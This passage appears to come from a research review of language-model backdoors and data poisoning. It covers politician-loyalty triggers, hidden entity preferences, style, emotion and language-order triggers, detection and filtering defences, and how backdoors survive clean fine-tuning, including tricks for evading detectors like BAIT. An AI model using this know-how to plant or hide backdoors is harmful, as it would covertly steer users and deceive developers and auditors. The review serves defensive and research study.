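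The table gives the share of test conversations in which the loyalty appeared when it should have, and the two shares in which it did not appear when one condition was not met. Lamerton and Roger call the latter two selectivity. The last three rows are for models trained on poisoned data diluted with ordinary conversations.

| Model | Loyalty appeared when both conditions held (%) | Stayed off without extreme intent (%) | Stayed off for other politicians (%) |
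|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0 | 98.0 | 99 |
| 7 billion | 69.5 | 98.5 | 100 |
| 32 billion | 70.0 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 7 billion, trained without refusals | 77.0 | 78.0 | 81 |
| 7 billion, 12.5% poisoned | 61.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 billion, 6.25% poisoned | 64.5 | 98.5 | 100 |
| 7 billion, 3.125% poisoned | 55.5 | 100 | 100 |

Model size made no visible difference, although the largest model has more than twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. The refusals did affect the results. Without them, the loyalty appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about the most affected of the other politicians and in none of 11 about the least affected, though these groups are small. The judge model also overcounted in this category, and after a manual check Lamerton and Roger suggest the true average misfire rate was nearer 13% than 19%.

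The model trained without refusals also misfired in 39% of conversations in which the user wanted to act against the politician. Lamerton and Roger conclude that it had learned to respond to extreme content about the politician, whichever side it took. To learn whose interests to serve, a model needs training examples that distinguish supporters from the politician's enemies, because both groups use the same name and often the same angry language.

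### The loyalty and the sunset phrase

For comparison, the same team trained a fixed-phrase backdoor whose trigger was a sentence about being fed up with a sunset and whose payload was a declaration of love for the politician. Activation jumped between 640 and 832 training samples and reached 100% by 896. Because the trigger and payload both differ from the loyalty's, this comparison alone cannot show which of them kept the loyalty near 70%, but other results from the study offer some evidence.

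The model trained without refusals had a much easier trigger to learn, since its data didn't require it to tell one politician from another or supporters from enemies. Its activation rate was 77%, against 69.5% for the model trained with refusals, and the confidence intervals overlap. The difficulty of learning the trigger's exact boundary therefore seems to explain only a small part of the shortfall from 100%. The payload could plausibly explain much of the rest. Encouraging extreme action goes against the model's earlier safety training and takes a different form in every conversation, whereas the declaration of love is one short sentence. Das and colleagues also found almost no difference between string and topic triggers when the payload and the source of the poisoned answers were the same.

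Part of the gap may still come from the trigger. The sunset sentence was identical in training and testing, while the loyalty had to activate in unfamiliar conversations written by another model. In audits where an automated auditor improvised the conversations, the loyalty appeared only 40–50% of the time, even when the auditor knew both conditions. A model may fail to show the payload because it does not recognise the situation or because it did not learn the payload, and the activation rate does not distinguish the two. Two more models would separate these causes, one trained to show the loyal behaviour after the sunset sentence and one trained to declare love under the political conditions.

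The figure of 896 samples also understates the training needed for the fixed phrase, because the model learned the payload long before it learned to produce it only when the phrase was present. At around 1,024 samples, the model declared its love on 21% of inputs that did *not* contain the phrase, and this rate fell to 1% only at 16,000 samples. A fair comparison of how quickly models learn the two backdoors would use 16,000 samples for the phrase, since the loyalty was already precise at the end of its training.

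### What "persists" means for the loyalty

Lamerton and Roger report that the attack "persists" at poisoning rates of 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%, meaning that the model still learned the loyalty when they mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in the same training run. They did not test whether the loyalty survives further training on clean data.

The model saw about 48,000 poisoned conversations in each of the three runs, mixed with increasing numbers of ordinary ones. At the lowest poisoning rate, the total was roughly 1.5 million conversations. The loyalty appeared in 55.5–64.5% of the test conversations, with no steady trend as the rate fell. This fits the finding of Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. The ordinary conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Probably few of them involved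 extremists who support the politician, so training on them would have done little to weaken the model's response to such users. Yan and colleagues did see steering weaken when they added clean examples about Biden himself, so adding general conversations is a mild test of whether the loyalty persists.

### Steering without naming the target

Draganov and colleagues removed the entity from the training data. They instructed a teacher model to love a target and to answer briefly, then gave it the general-purpose questions from the Alpaca dataset. They deleted every example that matched any of roughly 100 patterns associated with the target or in which a judge model detected the slightest favourable sentiment. The remaining examples looked like terse answers to unrelated questions, such as a temperature conversion. They then trained other models on these answers and asked them 50 versions of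 questions such as "name your favourite president".

The targets were Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin, Catholicism and the United Kingdom. Models trained on answers the teacher wrote without the hidden instruction almost never named them. GPT-4.1, trained on answers that Gemma 3, a smaller model from a different company, wrote with the instruction, named Reagan 80% of the time, Catholicism 64%, the United Kingdom 50% and Stalin 33%. These figures come from the control condition, in which the researchers discarded a random tenth of the data. The researchers don't know how the preference passes from teacher to student, but they suggest that models learn shared associations between wording and entities during pre-training, so slight habits in the teacher's phrasing lead the student to favor the same target.

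Draganov and colleagues repeated the attack for 30 public figures with three sizes of Gemma 3. In the largest model, the share of answers naming Neil Armstrong rose by 54 percentage points and the share naming Nelson Mandela by 48. The shares for George Orwell, Angela Merkel and Pablo Picasso did not change at any size. Figures that a model already favored tended to gain more, but the trend was weak, and Orwell did not gain even though the models preferred him to most of the others. An attacker could not reliably predict which figures the attack would work for.

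In all of these experiments the entity is only a target, but Draganov and colleagues also tested one entity as the trigger and another as the target. A model instructed to love Reagan reworded the questions, and a model instructed to love Catholicism wrote the answers. After filtering out references to both, they trained models on a mix of 25,000 of these examples and 25,000 clean ones. They then asked the models about their favourite religion, sometimes adding a few words of context. Models gave Catholic answers most often when the context mentioned Reagan, less often when it mentioned the United States, and least often when it mentioned robotics or jazz or when there was no context.

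Reagan's name did not appear in the training data, so the models could not have learned to react to it as a string. This is better evidence than the Biden experiments that a trigger can be an entity, which the name is only one way to invoke. The effect on questions about the United States suggests that the trigger also covers topics related to Reagan, without a clear boundary. Training models to praise Reagan when asked about Catholicism worked much worse, and the researchers do not explain why.

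The full title of their paper states that the poisoning can "survive data-level defences", which here means eleven ways of cleaning the data before training. The most disruptive was having another model paraphrase every answer, which lowered GPT-4.1's rate of naming Reagan from 80% to 60% and Stalin from 33% to 8%. None of the eleven involves training the poisoned model further, so the results do not show whether the preference would survive later clean fine-tuning.

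The hidden preference might be fragile, because the strength of the attack depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Clean answers to unrelated questions seem to counteract the preference directly, perhaps because it lies in the model's general manner of answering. If so, clean fine-tuning on almost any subject might weaken it, as it weakened the spin in summaries. The loyalty to a politician was much less sensitive to dilution.

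### Implanted stances and ordinary opinions

A model that speaks badly of a public figure may have a backdoor, or it may have read a great deal of criticism of that person. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, use a definition that covers both. On their account, a model M has a semantic backdoor if its answers fall within some set Y far more often when a concept is present in the prompt x than when it is absent:

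P(M(x) ∈ Y | T(x) = 1) ≫ P(M(x) ∈ Y | T(x) = 0)

Here T(x) equals 1 if the prompt x contains the concept. The formula includes no attacker, and the paper states that such a backdoor can arise by accident from biased data. Taken literally, the formula would also apply to any model that is usually hostile about Al Capone and seldom about anyone else.

They first implanted a stance on purpose by fine-tuning four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 hostile question-and-answer pairs about one public figure, whom they do not name, and 100 balanced pairs on other subjects. Afterwards, between 73% and 88% of the answers about this person were negative. On a five-point scale, answers about the person averaged 2.0 to 2.4, and answers to the control questions averaged 3.4 to 3.8. This suggests that 100 hostile examples are enough to implant a stance, but both sets of questions were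 put to the poisoned models, so the comparison does not show how hostile each model was before the poisoning.

They then built a detection tool called RAVEN and applied it to five released models that they had not altered. RAVEN collects six answers from each model to each of 360 prompts on 12 sensitive topics. A language model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and RAVEN calculates how varied they are. It looks for prompts on which one model always gives the same answer while other models answer differently. The suspicion score is the average of the model's consistency and the share of other models that disagree with it, both measured from 0 to 1. If all six of a model's answers agree and all four other models answer differently, the score is 1, which Min and colleagues report as 100.

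RAVEN flagged anomalies on 9 of the 12 topics. GPT-4o scored as high as 100 on climate change, for portraying cautious approaches as undermining urgency, and Mistral 7B scored 92.5 for consistently praising Tesla's corporate governance. Min and colleagues describe these as previously undetected semantic backdoors, which fits their definition but is not evidence of poisoning. Developers train their models to answer consistently on contested subjects, and different developers make different choices, which would produce the pattern that RAVEN flags. RAVEN could also miss real poisoning. If several developers trained on the same poisoned public dataset, their models would agree and the score would fall.

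The difficulty is clear in one case, in which RAVEN flagged the unaltered Llama 3.1 for consistently negative treatment of a public figure. The paper withholds this person's name too, but it appears to be the same person as in the first experiment. The researchers had trained a hostile stance into a copy of that model, and RAVEN reported a similar stance in the original.

An auditor can at least list the names of entities. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed inserting each name from a list of candidates into test articles and measuring how much the model's output changes. With 40 company names, the method correctly identified "Twitter" as the trigger in three spun models, but it works only if the real trigger is on the list. Lamerton and Roger tried a similar comparison on their loyal model, using five techniques such as asking the model directly. When the auditor knew the activating conditions,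 these techniques revealed the loyalty in 18% of attempts that named the right politician and 4–8% of attempts that named one of four others. The techniques found nothing when the auditor didn't know the politician. Lamerton and Roger consider it impractical to try every plausible politician with every plausible condition.

A successful search establishes only that the model treats one name differently from others. To show that someone implanted the difference, an auditor needs the same model from before the suspect training. That version is available if the model was fine-tuned from open weights that are still public. If the slant entered during pre-training, no earlier version exists to compare with. Without a clean baseline, an outside auditor also cannot measure how much of an implanted opinion later training has removed.

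## Writing style as the trigger

A style trigger depends on how a text is written, so the text can be about any subject, whereas a topic or entity trigger limits what the text can be about. The same backdoor can respond to a question about databases and one about gardening if both are written in the style of the King James Bible. An attacker can therefore add a style to any request, as with a fixed string, but without a telltale word to search for.

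### Rewriting film reviews

Qi and colleagues introduced two such attacks in 2021, both on classifiers, which assign labels to texts. In one, which later papers call StyleBkd, they rewrote some of the training texts in a style such as biblical English, and the classifier learned to give the attacker's label to anything in that style. The other, SynBkd, used a sentence structure as the trigger, such as a subordinate clause followed by a comma and the main clause.

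StyleBkd needed a collection of texts in the chosen style and a separate model trained to imitate it. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) replaced both with a request to GPT-3.5. Its attack, LLMBkd, worked with 14 styles, including those of Jane Austen and a sports commentator. It also kept every label correct, so that a person checking the data would find nothing mislabelled. In a set of film reviews, for instance, the poisoned reviews were all favourable, labelled as favourable and written in a biblical style. Few of the other reviews sounded biblical, so the classifier learned to treat biblical language as a sign of praise. It would then classify a hostile review as favourable if someone rewrote it in that style.

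With poison equal to 1% of the clean film reviews, or about 69 examples, the biblical version of LLMBkd succeeded 92% of the time. Under the same rule that poisoned examples keep their correct labels, StyleBkd with biblical English succeeded 19% of the time and SynBkd 27%. The choice of style also mattered, as GPT-3.5's imitation of tweets succeeded only 26% of the time.

You et al. found that poisoned examples work better when they are hard to classify. If a review is obviously favourable, the classifier can get it right without using the style. When they picked the examples that a clean classifier was most likely to get wrong, SynBkd's success rate rose to 52% and StyleBkd's to 45%. With this selection, reviews that GPT-3.5 had reworded with no style requested produced the attacker's label 40% of the time, and reworded news articles did so 96% of the time. GPT-3.5's ordinary prose is apparently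 distinctive enough to act as a trigger.

Attack success rates for style triggers should be read with some caution, because a clumsy rewrite can change a text's meaning, and a classifier may then change its answer even without a backdoor. You et al. had five graduate students label 600 original and rewritten reviews. The students disagreed with the intended label least often on GPT-3.5's rewrites.

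### Six styles in a chatbot

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, extended style triggers to models that write their own answers. The six trigger styles were biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal and step-by-step. The payload was a sentence recommending a website, inserted into an otherwise helpful answer. They imagine a company that uses the model to draft replies to support tickets, and an attacker who submits a ticket containing biblical sentences.

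They used LoRA to fine-tune four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 500 examples from the Alpaca dataset, with a poisoning rate of 20%. For comparison, they trained the same payload into the same models with three other triggers: a rare word, a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film, and plain paraphrasing by GPT-3.5.

The table averages their results over the four models. The first two columns of figures come from new Alpaca questions, and the last two come from real customer-support tickets, a kind of text not in the training data. The last column gives the share of tickets without the trigger on which the payload appeared.

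| Trigger | Success, ordinary training (%) | Success, modified training (%) | Success on tickets, modified training (%) | False activations on tickets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 96 | 97 | 96 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | 82 | 96 | 96 | 14 |
| Biblical | 76 | 95 | 99 | 2 |
| Poetic | 69 | 90 | 98 | 9 |
| Shakespearean | 61 | 95 | 97 | 1 |
| Informal | 50 | 83 | 88 | 6 |
| Legal | 49 | 86 | 93 | 29 |
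| Step-by-step | 58 | 95 | 95 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrase | 38 | 44 | 85 | 68 |

Under ordinary training, every style was harder to learn than the rare word. The gap was widest in Llama 3.1, where the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time with the word, 2% with the legal style and 1.5% with the step-by-step style. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the payload, which is one short sentence in a long answer and so contributes little to the error that training reduces. They added two terms to that error, one that rewards the model for giving the payload a high probability after a triggered question and one that penalises it for doing so after a clean question.

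This raised the average success of the six styles from 60% to 91%, so the diagnosis is at least partly right. But the diagnosis cannot explain why the styles did worse than the word, since the payload was the same for both. The models and stage of training were also the same, so this comparison is good evidence that models need more training to learn a style than a word.

False activation rates varied widely between styles. The backdoors triggered by Biblical and Shakespearean prose, which hardly ever appears in support tickets, almost never misfired. The legal-style backdoor misfired on 29% of clean tickets on average and on 73.5% in Llama 3.1, perhaps because people who complain to a company tend to write formally. Resemblance to the trigger is unlikely to explain why the backdoor keyed to the sentence about a 3D film also misfired on 36.5% of clean tickets in Llama 3.1, since few of those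 customers would have been discussing 3D films. Some models seem to have learned their trigger too loosely, regardless of its type.

Wei and colleagues write that the backdoor remains effective in "unknown downstream tasks", by which they mean that it worked on the tickets. They did not train the poisoned models further on clean data, so their results show that a style trigger carries over to new text but not that it survives further training. They also tested putting an instruction to watch for the style in a hidden system prompt. This version reached 90% on the tickets with GPT-4 and biblical English, but it does not train the backdoor into the model.

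### Emotional tone

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* uses the emotion in a request as the trigger. The researchers sort emotions on two scales, pleasant to unpleasant and calm to agitated, which gives four combinations, such as hostile (unpleasant and agitated) and cold (unpleasant and calm). A language model rewrote ordinary instructions in the chosen tone, and the researchers preferred the rewrites closest in meaning to the originals. The payload was a fixed sentence about humanity not dominating artificial intelligence.

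One study poisoned 364 of roughly 36,400 Alpaca examples (1%) and fine-tuned four models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The payload appeared in responses to 99.3% to 99.8% of emotional requests. On two classification tasks, the success rate was between 98.25% and 100%.

Angry text is full of capitals and exclamation marks, so the model could have learned to respond to those instead of the anger. To check, the researchers added capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji to neutral requests. The payload appeared 45% of the time on average, and 66% in Qwen2.5. When they removed the same features from emotional requests, it still appeared 93% of the time. They conclude that surface features alone cannot trigger the backdoor. That is too strong given the 45% rate, but the 93% rate clearly shows that the model had learned more than these features.

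The model may still have learned vocabulary, because the hostile examples contain swear words and stock outbursts that this test left in place. But cold, detached requests produced the payload 93% of the time and humble ones 98%. Neither tone depends on swearing, which helps rule out those words as a full explanation. The model could still be reacting to words typical of each tone, but these would form a large, loose vocabulary rather than a short list.

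Neutral requests never produced the payload, and neither did emotional requests that the researchers had rewritten in a neutral tone. But these tests used neutral text, and a backdoor triggered by hostility would also respond to any angry customer, which the attacker cannot prevent.

### Languages in a fixed order

*CL-Attack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a sequence of languages as the trigger. The attacker splits a text into three parts and translates them so that the first is in Chinese, the second in English and the third in German. The content, words and tone can all vary. The trigger is a structure with no meaning of its own, and a program that identifies languages could test for it exactly.

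A fixed order of languages within a text is a borderline case of a style, and the model learned this trigger more precisely than models learn styles. Zheng and colleagues poisoned 200 of 4,000 examples (5%) in each of three tasks: judging film reviews, predicting product ratings and answering questions about a passage. In Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded every time on all three. Using a different translation program, which changed the wording, made no difference. Replacing one language, dropping one or swapping two reduced the success rate to zero.

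StyleBkd, rebuilt for comparison with biblical English as the trigger, succeeded 84.5% of the time on film reviews, 78.5% on product ratings and 56% on questions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it also cut accuracy on clean film reviews from 96% to 59%. No other attack in the comparison harmed normal performance nearly as much.

### Filters that look for odd text

Several defences inspect text without changing the model. The best known, ONION, removes each word in turn and uses a language model to measure how much the perplexity of the text falls. This exposes a nonsense trigger word, but a style is spread over the whole sentence, so removing any one word changes little.

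Wei et al. found that ONION flagged 78.5% to 83% of texts containing the rare word, 0% to 11% of texts in the six styles, and 1.5% to 3% of clean texts. Some of the styled texts were more predictable than the originals because a language model had written them. In the emotion study, ONION cut the success rate of a backdoor that needed two trigger words from 90% to 12%, while the emotional backdoor's success rate stayed at 99%. You et al. also found that ONION did nothing against film reviews written in a biblical style.

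Zheng and colleagues applied the ONION filter to both the training data and the test questions, which cut the success rate of a fixed-sentence trigger on film reviews from 100% to 4.5%. With the filter, the success rate of a Biblical English trigger rose to 93.5% on film reviews and 97.5% on product ratings, but fell from 56% to 25% on questions about a passage. This kind of filter can therefore weaken a style trigger, although style triggers usually get through.

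CUBE, a defence that removes clusters of suspicious examples from the training data before training, has had more mixed results. In the emotion study, it caught none of the 55 poisoned examples in a small set of questions. The researchers take such failures as a sign that defences based on local features are inherently ineffective against style. You et al. got a different result when they used CUBE on a large set of news articles. It cut the success of the biblical attack from 99.9% to 17.6% and that of an attack in Gen-Z slang from 99.6% to 14.2%, but it did nothing against either biblical attack on abuse detection. A distinctive style in a thousand articles probably forms a cluster that is easier to find than a few dozen emotional questions.

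Style triggers offer no special protection against defenses that target the payload. Wei and colleagues scanned their models with BAIT, which searches for a sentence that a model is unusually likely to produce. It found the payload in 82.5% to 97.5% of the models with style triggers and in 80% of those with the rare word. An attacker can evade BAIT by training the model to begin all its answers with the same harmless sentence, which cut detection across all triggers from 91% to 32%. The emotion study tested CleanGen, which compares the model's word choices with those of a clean model as it writes and replaces suspicious ones. CleanGen eliminated the payload for both emotional and word triggers, with almost no effect on ordinary answers. However, it needs a trusted clean model trained for the same task, and it leaves the backdoor in the weights.

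### What clean retraining left

A backdoor that passes a filter may not survive retraining, and only two of these studies followed the poisoning with clean training. In the emotion study, the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models for four more passes over held-out Alpaca examples. All the backdoors had the same payload and entered at the same stage, so the comparison isolates the effect of the trigger unusually well. The table gives attack success rates.

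| Trigger | Llama 2, before (%) | Llama 2, after (%) | Vicuna, before (%) | Vicuna, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 99.6 | 94.1 | 99.3 | 90.4 |
| Phrase stating the year | 99.2 | 80.9 | 98.6 | 75.1 |
| Phrase "Discussing OpenAI" | 99.1 | 61.4 | 98.8 | 59.6 |
| Two words that must both appear | 90.0 | 74.3 | 85.9 | 69.6 |
| Sentence structure, "dynamic" version | 98.8 | 85.5 | 98.1 | 87.3 |
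| Sentence structure, "static" version | 99.1 | 0.6 | 99.2 | 85.0 |

A clean model would never write the payload sentence, so there is no baseline to subtract. The emotional tone trigger kept 95% of its effect in Llama 2 and 91% in Vicuna, more than any other trigger. The phrase stating the year kept 82% and 76%, and the OpenAI phrase kept 62% and 60%.

The paper labels the OpenAI row "VPI", after the attack of Yan and colleagues, but the trigger in this row is a fixed phrase at the start of an instruction unrelated to OpenAI. The row is therefore evidence about a fixed-phrase trigger, and it doesn't show how long a model would keep slanting its answers to real questions about OpenAI.

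The emotional trigger's lead is also less certain than the table suggests. On news classification with Llama 2, it kept a 99.95% success rate after clean training, but both fixed phrases kept 100%. Results for sentence structure varied widely between tasks. The static version disappeared from Llama 2 on instructions but survived on news (99.7%), while the dynamic version survived on instructions but fell to 4.25% on news. The researchers report one figure for each retraining, and swings this large suggest that another run could give quite different results. Still, the emotional trigger beat both phrases in two different models, which is some evidence that it is more persistent.

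Zheng and colleagues found nearly the opposite for style. They retrained their poisoned Llama 3 models on randomly chosen clean examples from the same dataset. The table gives the success rate before and after retraining.

| Trigger | Film reviews (%) | Product ratings (%) | Questions about a passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100 → 56 | 75 → 50.5 | 67 → 43 |
| Fixed sentence | 100 → 75 | 100 → 84.5 | 99 → 86.5 |
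| Biblical style | 84.5 → 49 | 78.5 → 27 | 56 → 32.5 |
| Order of languages | 100 → 100 | 100 → 86 | 100 → 86 |

After retraining, the biblical style had the lowest success rate on every task, but this exaggerates the difference on film reviews and questions, where it also started lowest. It retained 58% of its effect on film reviews, about the same as the rare word's 56%. It retained less than the rare word on product ratings (34% against 67%) and questions (58% against 64%). The fixed sentence retained between 75% and 87%.

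Even these figures may overstate how well the style trigger persists. Zheng and colleagues list a success rate of exactly zero for models without a backdoor. This looks more like a convention than a measurement, since a classifier that gets 5.5% of reviews wrong should sometimes give the attacker's label by mistake. Their biblical rewrites also changed the meaning of the product reviews and passages more than any other trigger did. If a clean model would have given the attacker's label to some of these garbled texts, the true retained effect is smaller than reported.

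They attribute the result to style features being complex and hard to forget during fine-tuning. If so, the style trigger should have outlasted the string triggers, but it did not.

A better explanation for the disagreement between the two studies may be how well each model learned its trigger. Before retraining, the emotional backdoor worked almost perfectly after 364 examples fluently rewritten by a language model, while the biblical one had 200 examples and worked 56% to 85% of the time. Wei and colleagues' results show that models need more training to learn a style than a word, and a partly learned association may be easier to lose. Initial strength cannot be the full explanation, because in the emotion study the OpenAI phrase started at 99% and lost more than the pair of words, which started at 90%. The two studies also differ in models, payloads and fine-tuning methods.

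You and colleagues tested what happens when the defender has clean examples in the trigger style. Their defence, REACT, assumes that somebody has already noticed the attack and collected instances of it. The defender writes new examples in the same style with the correct, opposite label, adds them to the training data and retrains the classifier. With four new examples for every five poisoned ones, the success rate of the biblical attack fell from 97% to 51% on film reviews, from 99.9% to 5% on one abuse-detection dataset and from 99% to 26% on another. The film-review result took about 55 new examples. Clean examples in the trigger style can therefore undo the association. Since the poisoned examples stay in the data, this resembles Yan and colleagues' experiment with clean questions about Biden more than later fine-tuning.

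### How style differs from topic

Topics come up every day, but how often a style does depends on which one the attacker picks. Almost nobody writes to a help desk in biblical English, so a backdoor triggered by that style would rarely activate unless someone used it deliberately. People often write informally or angrily, so ordinary users would soon encounter a backdoor triggered by either style. You et al. note that distinctive styles tend to make more effective triggers but are easier to spot as outliers in the training data. An attacker who chooses a common style to avoid detection gets a trigger that is harder to teach and that activates by accident. GPT-3.5's default prose was the extreme case in Wei et al.'s comparison, with a success rate of 44% on Alpaca questions and false activations on 68% of clean tickets.

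The biblical-style trigger in Zheng and colleagues' tests lost much of its strength, although a backdoor triggered by a rare style ought to be hard to remove by accident. Such a style is even less likely than a topic to appear in a company's later training data.

Paraphrasing is likely to work better against style triggers than against topic triggers. If a program rewords every question before the model reads it, a question about Joe Biden is still about Joe Biden, but a question in biblical English may come out in plain prose. The clearest evidence that this can work comes from the emotion study, where rewriting emotional requests in a neutral tone cut the success rate from between 93% and 99% to zero. However, the researchers were checking what the model had learned and already knew that emotion was the trigger. Someone defending a model in use would not know which quality of the text to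 remove and would have to remove them all.

Zheng and colleagues tried something closer to a real defence. They translated each mixed-language text into one of its languages, both in the training data and when using the model. This removed all the language mixing that defined the trigger, but the attack still succeeded 33% to 36% of the time. They suspect that machine translation produces distinctive wording and that the model learned to react to it. Draganov and colleagues found that paraphrasing poisoned answers before training weakened a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan but did not eliminate it.

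Rewording every input also hurts honest users, because a model asked to improve a poem or soften an angry email needs to see the original wording. The paraphraser also has its own style. In both the GPT-3.5 attack that Wei and colleagues tested and the unstyled version of LLMBkd, the trigger was the way a chatbot rewords text. A defender who used that chatbot to clean up incoming questions would add the trigger to every one.

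## What later fine-tuning on clean data does to a trigger

Most developers who fine-tune a downloaded model want it to learn a task and don't know whether it has a backdoor. Training on clean data can still weaken a backdoor in two ways. In direct correction, some clean examples contain the trigger and show normal behaviour, which teaches the model to drop the payload. In general drift, no clean examples contain the trigger, but training on them changes weights that the backdoor also depends on.

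A formula in Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, covers both cases. Let L measure how improbable the model finds the payload when the trigger is present, so that a low L means a strong backdoor. A gradient is the direction, among all possible changes to the weights, in which such a measure rises fastest. Each training step moves the weights a small distance, set by the learning rate η, against the gradient of the clean examples. The backdoor's L after one step is then roughly

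L(after) ≈ L(before) − η × (G_backdoor · G_clean)

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, zero when they are orthogonal and negative when they point in opposing directions. When it is negative, the clean step raises L and weakens the backdoor.

Training on a clean example that contains the trigger works strongly against the backdoor. Suppose the model gives the payload's first word a probability of 90% after the trigger. The clean example can raise the probability of the normal first word only by lowering that 90%. An example without the trigger might weaken the backdoor slightly, strengthen it slightly or leave it unchanged, but slight weakening can add up over thousands of steps. The formula holds only for one small step because the gradients change as the weights move, and Zhan and colleagues warn that it can't predict the result of a whole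 training run.

### The coverage argument

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a backdoored model on 50,000 clean examples, 0.2% of which concern nuclear power. If that topic is the trigger, 100 of the examples contain it, so training can directly correct how the model responds to it. If the trigger is instead the nonsense word "velqor", none of the examples contain it, and training can weaken the backdoor only through incidental changes to the model's weights.

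Each of the 100 examples corrects the backdoor only if its answer contradicts the payload. If the payload is contempt for nuclear power, a question about when France opened its first reactor doesn't help, because a backdoored model and a clean one would give the same date. A clean answer that happens to be critical of nuclear power could even strengthen the backdoor. A payload such as a fixed advertising sentence is easier to correct, because every normal answer omits it.

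The table illustrates this with invented frequencies, assuming that 30% of the examples in each row invite an opinion and have a fair answer.

| Trigger | Share of clean data | Examples inside the trigger | Corrections to a contemptuous payload | Corrections to a fixed-sentence payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "velqor" | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear power | 0.2% | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| One small company | 0.002% | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
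| Biblical English | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Informal writing | 10% | 5,000 | 1,500 | 5,000 |

A smaller clean dataset is also less likely to contain the trigger. A trigger with frequency f appears on average n × f times in n examples, and the chance that it never appears is about e^(−nf). With 1,000 clean examples instead of 50,000, a developer would expect two on nuclear power and have a 13.5% chance of getting none. For the small company, the chance of getting none is 37% even with 50,000 examples.

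This predicts that topic triggers should fade faster than string triggers when the clean data covers the topic, and no faster when it doesn't. A style that nobody uses should behave like a string trigger. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, clean questions about Joe Biden diluted the slant, which fits the prediction about topics, but the model was trained on them alongside the poisoned examples, not afterwards.

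*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) studied models that many participants train on their own data while a server averages the results. An attacker could plant a backdoor in a single round, but the other participants' clean training then weakened it. In one experiment, an image classifier learned to label certain cars as birds. The backdoor worked better when the trigger was a striped wall behind the car than when it was green paint. The researchers suspect that green cars were closer to the images the other participants held. In a next-word prediction model, backdoors also tended to fade faster if the trigger was a common phrase such as "like driving".

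These explanations are guesses, because the researchers did not count how often anything resembling a trigger occurred in the clean data. They had also given the attacker every image with the trigger features, so no clean image could correct the backdoor directly. They explain the durability of rare phrases more specifically. In the word predictor, 94% of the weights were embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and participants updated only the embeddings of words in their own data, so few participants changed the weights for a rare phrase. This protection is much weaker in a modern language model, where embeddings are a small share of the weights and most of the others change at every step, whichever words the examples contain.

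### Rare words that did not last

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that a trigger made of rare words often doesn't survive clean training well, which is evidence against the idea that rarity protects strings. They poisoned three small models on the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was a string of 3 to 15 rare tokens at the end of the review, and the payload was a refusal to answer. They then trained the models on clean reviews, and after that on programming and mathematics problems with some clean reviews mixed in.

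The table gives attack success rates for this trigger and for a second one, whose words the researchers chose to be easy for the model to learn.

| Model | Trigger | On release (%) | After clean reviews (%) | After code and mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Rare words | 100 | 70 | under 30 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Rare words | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaMA3.2, 1 billion | Rare words | 87 | 4 | 2 |
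| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Easily learned words | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Easily learned words | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| LLaMA3.2, 1 billion | Easily learned words | 100 | 77 | 29 |

The rare words almost stopped working as triggers in two of the three models, although the clean reviews contained no triggers. This is probably partly because the backdoors started out weak. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rare words worked less than half the time before any clean training. But a weak start isn't the whole explanation, because the success rate of the easily learned words in the same model fell from 100% to 4%.

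The kind of clean data probably mattered too. A triggered input was an ordinary film review with a few strange words at the end. Training on clean reviews makes the model more likely to give a normal label after any review, and some of that effect should carry over to reviews with the strange words attached. Clean examples that resemble triggered ones apart from the trigger can therefore partly correct the model's response to triggered inputs, even if they don't contain the trigger.

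However, the last column suggests that training on unrelated material can matter even more. In the smallest model, the easily learned trigger still worked 91% of the time after training on clean reviews, and the round of code and mathematics cut this to 15%. That round included some clean reviews, so the unrelated problems may not account for the whole drop. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 4% to 17%. A clean model would not be expected to refuse to label a review, so the rise is either a real recovery of the trigger or variation between runs.

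Attackers can also optimise a trigger to last. The triggers that Cui and colleagues optimised this way still worked 99% to 100% of the time after both rounds.

A fourth attack, BadEdit, plants a backdoor by changing a finished model's weights directly. Cui and colleagues report that it persisted almost perfectly in the two larger models, with success rates of 49% and 53% on release and between 52% and 55% after fine-tuning on clean data. They used its inventors' setup, without the refusal payload. If the payload was one of the two labels, a clean model would also produce it about half the time, and the retained effect could be close to zero.

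The results for emotional triggers are another reason to doubt that coverage alone determines how well a backdoor persists. The emotional backdoor lasted better than the backdoors triggered by either fixed phrase, though coverage was probably close to zero for all of them. The ordinary instructions used for retraining would have contained few hostile requests and almost certainly none of the fixed phrases.

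### When clean data passes a backdoor on

Clean data can also help a backdoor survive if it contains the features the backdoor relies on. In knowledge distillation, developers train a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) tested distillation from an image classifier with a backdoor, using only clean images. Attacks with artificial triggers worked almost perfectly on the teacher and almost never on the student. The paper's own attack, DAR, ties the backdoor to features that also appear in ordinary images, and the student inherited it.

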